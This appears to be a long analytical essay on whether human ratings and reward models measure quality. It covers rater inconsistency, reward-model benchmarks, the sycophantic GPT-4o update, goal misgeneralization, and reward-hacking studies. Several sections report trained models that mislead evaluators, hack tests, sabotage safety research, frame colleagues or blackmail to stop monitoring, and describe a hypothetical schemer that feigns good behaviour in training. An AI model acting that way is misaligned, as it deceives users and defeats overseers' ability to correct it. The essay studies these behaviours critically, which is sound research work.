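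Psychologists often judge a test by how well it agrees with an expert's opinion, which may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl described a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. If a test indicates that the patient isn't rigid, either the test or the psychiatrist could be wrong. Likewise, if a reward model scores one response higher and a rater prefers another, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which response is better.

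A measure can start from human judgement and become more trustworthy than that judgement. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists looked for whatever was holding him back or misleading his teachers, rather than concluding that the test had failed. A reward model would deserve this kind of trust only if its scores predicted things other than ratings, such as whether a program runs or whether a pupil learns.

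### Asking the same question twice

Before comparing raters' judgements with anything else, we can check whether the judgements agree with themselves:

- **Time.** A rater who sees the same response again next week should give it about the same score.
- **Wording.** Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words should get about the same rating for harm.
- **Order.** A rater should choose the same response whichever one she reads first.
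- **Format.** A rater who chooses A over B should also give A the higher rating when she scores them separately.

People often fail checks like these. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, then put a higher price on the long shot. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on some political issues were only weakly related to the answers they had given to the same questions in a much earlier survey. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Psychologists call such answers *non-attitudes*.

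Lambert and colleagues list the existence of human preferences as the first assumption behind RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should test this assumption before they decide how to combine raters' answers. They distinguish four kinds of response, and looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored the same model's identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale:

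| Kind of response | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Something went wrong with the task, such as careless reading | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
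| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each kind differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask about constructed preferences more carefully, and fix the task when it produces artifacts. They would train on genuine preferences, using methods that allow for differences between people.

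The 44 cases show that some raters contradict themselves by a wide margin, but not how common this is, because the researchers selected cases that were inconsistent. The wider counts are hard to interpret. In one, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, or 20 per cent, had scores at least 15 points apart. In another, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs did, or 55 per cent. If the larger count includes different responses to the same prompt, many of the differences may reflect which response was better.

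The labels are also less secure than the scores. PRISM's raters usually scored several responses on one screen, so someone might give a greeting 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a friendlier one. She would have a preference, but her score would depend on the alternatives. Ghafouri and colleagues classified cases as non-attitudes partly because they could think of no plausible preference about the content. They reported that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, and took the strong link between content and label as evidence for their categories. This reasoning is close to circular, because the content had helped decide the label. They acknowledge that the classification was interpretive.

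The categories could be tested independently. One group of researchers could label the content without seeing any scores, and another could give new raters a "no preference" button. If the categories are right, raters should press the button much more often for greetings than for questions about Kanye West.

### Inconsistent raters and harmful prompts

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of these, mostly borderline cases, and asked 100 people to rate how harmful each one was from 0 to 100.

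Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. A single researcher judged three pairs equivalent and, in each of the other four, judged one prompt worse. On the equivalent pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request. On the other four pairs, raters scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points lower than the milder one about 8 per cent of the time. Some raters who seem inconsistent may just have disagreed with the researcher.

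Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would use. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so inconsistency was not just random error around a shared opinion.

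Filtering may have a smaller effect than the headline figure suggests. An appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may combine the two. Keeping a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, especially on borderline prompts, and we would need to know how many for comparison.

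Their measure of inconsistency has a more serious problem. For each rater, they divided the variance of her ratings on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for random sets of prompts she had rated. They counted a low ratio as consistent. But Li and colleagues designed the prompts on each theme to differ in how harmful they are.

Suppose that two people rate five prompts about privacy and five harmless ones, and that both would give exactly the same ratings again tomorrow:

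| | Privacy prompts | Harmless prompts | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Discriminating rater | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 0.88 |

Neither rater ever contradicts herself, but the strict one looks far more consistent and has the higher average. So the finding that consistent raters are stricter could partly come from the measure. The scores for equivalent prompts don't have this problem, but there are only three such pairs. Asking the same people to rate some prompts again would settle the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that it would be cheap. In a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250.

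Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same dataset differently, as evidence that people have different values. People who had seen more abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. But traits like these explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. Their better evidence is that AI models predict harm ratings more accurately when adapted to the individual rater. If someone rated prompts at random, adapting a model to her earlier ratings wouldn't help it predict her next one. So at least some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people, even if some raters have no opinion about some prompts.

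### Can variable choices still carry information?

Economists have long allowed for inconsistent choices. In a *random utility* model, an option's value to a person varies from one occasion to the next, and she chooses whichever is worth more to her at the time. Bradley–Terry is one such model. If a rater prefers A to B on 75 per cent of occasions, A's Bradley–Terry score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. Her changes of mind are evidence that her preference is weak, rather than a defect in the data.

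Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, but object that it doesn't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that depends on something the reward model shouldn't learn. Suppose a rater always picks the response she reads first. If the developers randomise the order, she will choose A half the time, and the model will correctly show no difference between A and B. But if A comes first 75 per cent of the time, the model will estimate the same gap of 1.10 as for the rater with a real preference.

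Averaging over many raters removes some of these effects but not others. In PluriHarms, 22 per cent of raters scored two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software more than 30 points apart, but these differences nearly cancelled out, giving average scores of 48.2 and 49.3. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so more raters would only have made the difference between the wordings more certain.

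Defenders of random utility can add a term for position or wording to the model. This works if the developers recorded the order and varied the wording, because the data can then show whether the term is zero. Without such variation, no model, however elaborate, can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the content. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' request for repeated and reworded items. Their request that developers discard inconsistent raters has less support, because they haven't tested whether this produces a better reward model.

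A rater's judgements can be perfectly consistent without measuring quality. A rater who always chooses the longer response passes all four checks, and so does one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developers wanted to know which response is kinder. To find out whether consistent judgements measure quality, we have to compare them with something else.

### Do better predictions make better language models?

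Developers use reward models partly to train good language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy on raters' preferences predicts how good the resulting language model is. The researchers used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, by DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 responses, and the reward model's scores determined which one the training favoured. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

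The best of the trained models scored 1216 on Arena's scale and the original scored 1178, so the trained model would win about 55 per cent of votes between the two. Four of the nine scored slightly lower than the original, though by less than the margin of error. The best predictor of a trained model's Arena score was how accurately its reward model had predicted other human votes. The correlation was 0.77 for overall accuracy and 0.80 for accuracy on the kinds of prompt where each reward model was less accurate. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, were negatively correlated with Arena scores.

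With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many predictors, which makes the best one look better than it is. They had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a test may measure differences among its top scorers poorly even if it separates good models from bad.

The experiment goes beyond checking a reward model against held-out comparisons, because people voted on new responses from newly trained models. But the final measure was still which response people preferred. If Arena's voters preferred confident mistakes and the reward models scored them highly, the correlation could be just as high.

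*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used correctness as the standard instead. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users, and the reward model usually has to score one good response above three bad ones. Reward models' scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with their success at *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one.

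Benchmark scores predicted the results of training less well. In six of the runs with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward models scored from 59.9 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but the trained language models all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on later tests. Training could also go much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different model families. A developer who chose the highest-scoring reward model could therefore end up with a worse language model.

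Noam Razin and colleagues offered part of an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the language model usually writes. Suppose that a language model writes A half the time and B half the time, and almost never writes C. A is the best response and C the worst:

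| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 |

In the simplest kind of training, the language model at first shifts from B to A at a speed proportional to the gap between their scores. It therefore learns 100 times faster from reward model 2, even though that model ranks B below C. A developer could stretch the scores of reward model 1, but she couldn't have detected the problem from its accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues also showed that a reward model can separate the usual responses of one language model but not those of another. This could be one reason why the match between a reward model and a language model matters so much.

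Accuracy on held-out preferences is thus some evidence that a reward model will be useful, but it isn't a substitute for training a language model with it and testing the result. How much that test shows depends on the standard used to judge the language model.

### When approval and correctness come apart

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues looked for a case where raters approve of worse answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known answers. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a language model's answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgements for answers the model gave before and after RLHF.

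After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. If the researchers had measured only approval, the training would have looked like a success. The experiment used models from 2024 and raters who had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models or to raters who can run the code, but it shows that approval can rise without any gain in correctness.

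Something similar happened a year later in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published two explanations.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) added that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users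 who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update.

In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, two measures that should have agreed did not, and OpenAI trusted the wrong one. The disagreement alone couldn't show whether the testers or the users were mistaken. A test for flattery could have helped. For example, an experimenter could give the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and see whether its verdict changes.

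This case is less clear-cut than Wen's experiment because there is no answer key for how supportive a chatbot should be. Many of the people who objected were users themselves, so the conflict could have been between users' first reactions and what they wanted on reflection, rather than between their preferences and some other standard.

### Are preferences the right standard?

Some economists and AI researchers would say that there is no standard beyond people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that the ultimate criterion of what is good for a person can only be her own wants and preferences. If we reject that criterion, somebody else gets to decide how she should live. Stuart Russell, one of the two researchers who set out inverse reinforcement learning, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences.

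Harsanyi and Russell both distinguish what a person prefers from what the person happens to pick. Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from the "true" ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Russell treats behaviour as evidence about preferences and expects people to make mistakes. On this view, the people in Wen's experiment who accepted wrong answers were mistaken by their own standards, since they wanted correct ones.

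If a rater's preference is what she would prefer if she were informed, her actual choices can be mistaken, which is an advantage. But this definition can also protect any claim about her preferences, because we can blame every choice that contradicts the claim on missing information. To keep the claim testable, we have to say beforehand which information matters. For example, we could predict that raters who chose a response will change their votes when we show them its errors. If they don't, they preferred it for some reason other than not knowing about the errors.

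Harsanyi's argument also applies better to people's preferences about their own lives than to judgements made on someone else's behalf, which supply most training data for chatbots. It supports a person's authority over what is good for her own life, but not a paid rater's authority over what a stranger with chest pains should read.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton reject preferences as the basic standard in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a list of preferences leaves out the values behind them, and that people may hold values that can't be compared on a single scale. For example, someone can choose an honest answer over a kind one without measuring honesty and kindness on the same scale. Sen had made a related objection to economists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social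 role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on them.

For example, pupils may give the highest ratings to a tutor who does their homework for them, but a tutor's job is to help them learn. An exam can test whether they have learned, so its results could show that the ratings are wrong.

A defender of preferences can reply that people would agree to such a standard only because they prefer tutors who teach. That seems right. Even so, people's preference for a kind of tutor, formed with time to think and hear objections, can conflict with their ratings of particular answers, and the proposal gives the considered preference priority. The harder disagreement is about what to do when people never agree on a standard. Someone who thinks that only preferences count can at least try to add them up, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues need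 a fair procedure for negotiating. Their approach is also no easier to test than one based only on preferences if the standard is as vague as "be a good assistant".

### Checkable answers and written rubrics

Developers don't need raters to judge whether an answer is right when a program can check it. Frick and colleagues used questions with checkable answers as a separate test of their nine reward models. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in mathematics, science, programming or a similar field, the models scored the correct one higher 56 to 69 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In programming, two of the models did worse than guessing. So reward models that predict human votes fairly well can still be poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

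Developers can also reward a language model directly for giving answers that pass the checking program. This removes the effect of raters' tendency to favour confident mistakes, but people still have to choose the questions and write the checks. Code that passes every test may also be slow or impossible to maintain. To use correctness as a test of preferences, Frick and colleagues had to assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic, but less so when nobody can follow the correct answer.

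The labels in *RewardBench 2* show how often human judgement comes back in, and how often a model's judgement does:

| Subject | How Malik and colleagues decided which responses were right |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | A program checked the instruction, and people checked that following it hadn't spoiled the response |
| Mathematics | Majority vote among answers, then a check of every item by hand |
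| Facts | Two language models judged each response separately, and the label stood only if they agreed |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every example |

The benchmark also includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring colours. A model that arbitrarily scores red above the other colours can fail this test. The researchers only need to know which answers are correct, so no rater has to judge whether red is a better answer than green.

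Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so developers increasingly grade responses with a *rubric*, a written list of what a good response should contain. A rubric for a question about chest pain might add points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for naming a drug without its risks. Two raters who disagree about which response is "better" may still agree about whether it mentions an ambulance. The rubric is also written before the response, so nobody can adjust it to justify a choice already made.

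Somebody has to decide what goes on a rubric and how many points each item is worth, and a rater or another model has to decide whether an item such as "explains the risks clearly" applies. If the same doctors write the rubric and then judge the responses, their agreement with it proves little. A better test would have two groups of doctors independently write rubrics for the same questions. If the two rubrics ranked the responses differently, at least one would be measuring its writers' tastes. If they agreed, we could test whether patients who read the high-scoring responses were more likely to call an ambulance when they needed one.

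## When reward is fixed in advance, does it predict what is learned?

A programmer who writes an artificial agent's reward function knows in advance what the reward is and can record every reward the agent gets, whereas a psychologist has to find out what rewards her rat. The claim that the agent does something more often because it was rewarded is then an ordinary causal claim, which can be false. For example, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the language model Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where it could have earned reward by cheating. On one set of tasks it never tried to cheat, so there was no cheating for the reward to strengthen.

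Meehl's trans-situational test checks whether a reinforcer that works on one response also works on others. With an artificial agent, we already know what was rewarded, so we can test how well those rewards predict what it will do in new situations.

### A coin at the end of the level

An early experiment showed that a complete record of rewards may not be enough to predict what an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

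The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent kept its skills but seemed to use them for a different goal.

The program rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. A program that gave a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end would have produced the same rewards at the same moments in every training level, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured one description over the other. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

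A third description fits too, since the agent might have learned to go to the wall. To test this, the researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level:

| What the agent may have learned | Training levels | Coin moved elsewhere | Wall it can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Reaches the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the wall | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Stops at the wall |
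| Move right | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Keeps going |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. A second component of the agent, the *critic*, estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. So two parts of the same agent had learned different things from the same rewards.

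"Moves right" may still be slightly too simple. An agent that can't see the coin will sometimes run into it, but the trained agents missed it somewhat less often than such an agent would. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. A standard trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and that may just be because it was better at staying alive.

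Small changes in training made a large difference to what agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result, and found that agents learned to get the coin anywhere in a level if its position in training varied within the rightmost fifth. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, the agent kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area around that corner during training. We can't tell from the reward function how much variation an agent will need to learn to seek the rewarded object.

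The learning algorithm also affects what is learned. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any information about reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck at the end.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whatever goes along with the reward and is easier to learn, or gives more frequent feedback, than the intended goal. In one of their mazes, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. One explanation is that colour is easier to learn than shape, but this is circular if the agent's choice is the only evidence. An experimenter could test the explanation separately by training one agent to find yellow things of any shape and another to find lines of any colour, and comparing how fast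 they learn. If the second agent learned faster, the explanation would be wrong.

### The same reward with different instructions

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. They trained language models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training, some of which had flaws that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. The models that learned to exploit the flaws also misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. When the training instructions presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not misbehave more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study and reports a replication.

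Both conditions used the same reward function and rewarded the same kind of behaviour. If the rewarded behaviour determined what a model learns, a sentence giving permission should have made no difference.

Jose and Stastny's replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. They trained the model five times with each set of instructions. One version of the permission read, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model deceived its users and whether it framed a colleague for breaking the rules.

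The models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Those that had permission to hack scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. But much of the difference comes from one test, in which the model can use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. Without that test, learning to hack raised the average only from 0.265 to 0.298. So the replication supports Anthropic's result, but the effect in this model was small.

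Two other teams had less success in reproducing the broader misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models usually learned to hack, but the broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. Two training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced models that framed a colleague in 65 and 39 per cent of tests. They also tried six instructions, from forbidding hacking to requesting it, and found no clear benefit from permitting it. But they trained only one model with each instruction, and results varied so much between runs that they could easily have missed an effect.

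Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wider variety of tasks. Both models learned to cheat, and did so on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no other new misbehaviour. Partway through training, the researchers added an instruction that cheating was evil and that the model must never do it. Cheating declined for a while and then returned, but the model still didn't misbehave in other ways. This is evidence against a natural explanation of Anthropic's result, that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general. If that explanation were right, an explicit ban should have led to more misbehaviour of other kinds.

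Yudelson and Ivanov list several possible reasons for the different result. Both models developed broad misbehaviour when the researchers trained them on examples of bad behaviour instead of with rewards, so an inability to develop it is probably not the main reason. The training may instead have been too short, or the cheating too varied for the model to form a single habit, but these explanations still need testing.

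### What permission may leave behind

Even where permission seems to work, it may only make the misbehaviour harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, with instructions that asked for it or excused it. The models answered the standard test questions well but misbehaved when the prompts looked more like those in training, even if the new instruction had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, also found that a model trained to write insecure code under an instruction to be evil showed some of the broader misbehaviour when told "You write secure code."

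These models learned by copying examples, so the experiments don't directly show what happens when a model learns from rewards. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misbehaviour, but still some, when the model trained on its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning.

These results fit Thorndike's law, under which satisfaction connects a response with a *situation*. Here the situation includes the model's instructions. A model that hacks with permission may learn to behave badly on similar prompts, while a model that hacks without permission may learn to do so more widely. But this explanation predicts little unless we can say beforehand which new prompts the model will treat as similar. Few people would have guessed that a model would treat a request for secure code as similar to an order to be evil.

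### Does a trained system pursue reward?

Even when we know what the reward is, we may not know whether the agent wants it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that a reward changes how an agent makes decisions, but that this doesn't make reward the agent's goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions at those moments are about rubbish, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. The robot has no reason to start thinking about the button unless such thoughts have led to reward before.

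One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The agent that ran past the coin illustrates this, but that experiment came before Turner's argument, and we couldn't have predicted from the argument which of the three an agent would learn to pursue.

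Turner's theory makes a prediction about reward itself. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. We could train the robot with the button out of its reach and later, when it understands what the button does, let it choose between pressing the button and putting rubbish away for no reward. Turner predicts that it will usually choose the rubbish. If robots trained this way reliably chose the button, they would be reward optimizers and he would be wrong. But he also expects capable agents to care about reward to a lesser degree, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how many button presses would count against the theory.

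The prediction is less certain for language models. They are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they could already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning would strengthen. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a different way to predict motives in December 2025, which they call the *behavioral selection model*. It asks which patterns of thought would cause a model to act in ways that preserve those patterns through training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, describes three kinds:

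- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something close to it, such as continued influence after training.
- A *schemer* wants power for some long-term purpose, and behaves well in training so that it will still have influence later.
- A *kludge* has a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as flattering the user and making particular tests pass.

If they performed as well as possible, all three would behave identically in training, including by hacking whenever that increased reward. They could behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue any plan very unlike what it did in training.

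If someone is willing to call a model any of the three after seeing what it does, no behaviour after training could count against the theory. But the theory does predict that a motive will lose influence if it earns less reward than another motive the model already has. For instance, we could start with a model that sometimes aims to solve the problem honestly and sometimes only to pass the tests, and train it on tasks where honest solutions fail. If the honest aim kept its influence on similar tasks even though cheating earned the reward, the prediction would be false.

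We can also test whether a particular model has a general desire for reward. Yudelson and Ivanov reasoned that such a model should have improved fairly evenly on every task where it could get reward by cheating. Their models instead cheated on tasks like those in training and often missed chances to cheat elsewhere. This looks more like a kludge than a fitness-seeker, but the models may have wanted the reward without being able to find a way to get it. An experimenter could check by asking the same model to look for a way to cheat. If it finds one when asked but doesn't look otherwise, lack of ability doesn't explain the missed chances.

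The follow-up also acknowledges that AI systems may reflect on their aims and change them, and that the selection model leaves this out even though it may be the main cause of their motives. If a prediction fails, a defender of the theory could always say that the system had reflected and changed its aims. To prevent this, the theory would need to specify when reflection changes motives and in what direction.

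### Predicting what will generalise

To predict behaviour in a new situation, we need to know more than the reward function, preferably something we can measure before training. One candidate is the model's attitude to the behaviour. Permission to reward hack, given in the instructions, had seemed to prevent broader misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny tried to give permission in advance. They trained a model on ordinary text mixed with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers were more favourable to hacking, even when someone argued against it, and more approving of its own hacks.

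They then trained it with the same rewards as before. These are the average misbehaviour scores without the blackmail test:

| Model | Before learning to hack | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the invented documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The model's stated opinion, measured before the training, clearly implied that the documents would reduce the increase. Instead, the increase was about four times as large, so the prediction was wrong, at least for this model and these documents.

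The researchers also wrote about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and these did have the effect they intended. After the model learned to hack, it cited consequences more often to justify its moral judgements. Neither the documents nor the rewards had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but struggle to override an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character that the model learned from ordinary text. This could explain both results, though they considered other possible causes and haven't ruled them out. A better test would measure how strongly a model already associates several pairs of traits, then use the results to predict which documents will work.

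Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a better predictor. They trained models to copy examples of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or code that worked only on the visible tests, and paired each example with an instruction that asked for that behaviour. Before training, they measured how strongly each instruction brought out the behaviour. The stronger this effect, the less the model tended to show the behaviour after training when the instruction was absent. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases.

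The fifth case was a model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. No instruction made it cheat, so the measurement couldn't predict which instructions would work, yet some worked well. The rule also didn't capture how much small differences in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Jose has since reported, in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, that more complex traits need more detailed instructions. The experiments by Wichers and colleagues, like those on hidden misbehaviour, used examples instead of rewards, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

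The rule is still a useful addition because it predicts a difference between models that copy the same examples, and that prediction could be wrong. Without additions like this, a theory of reward can't predict what an agent will do in a new situation, so it is incomplete but not empty. It would be empty if we defined the reward as whatever the agent turns out to pursue. We would then say that the agent in CoinRun had been rewarded for moving right all along, and its behaviour in the new levels could not have surprised us. The experiment was informative because the program had already defined the reward as the coin.
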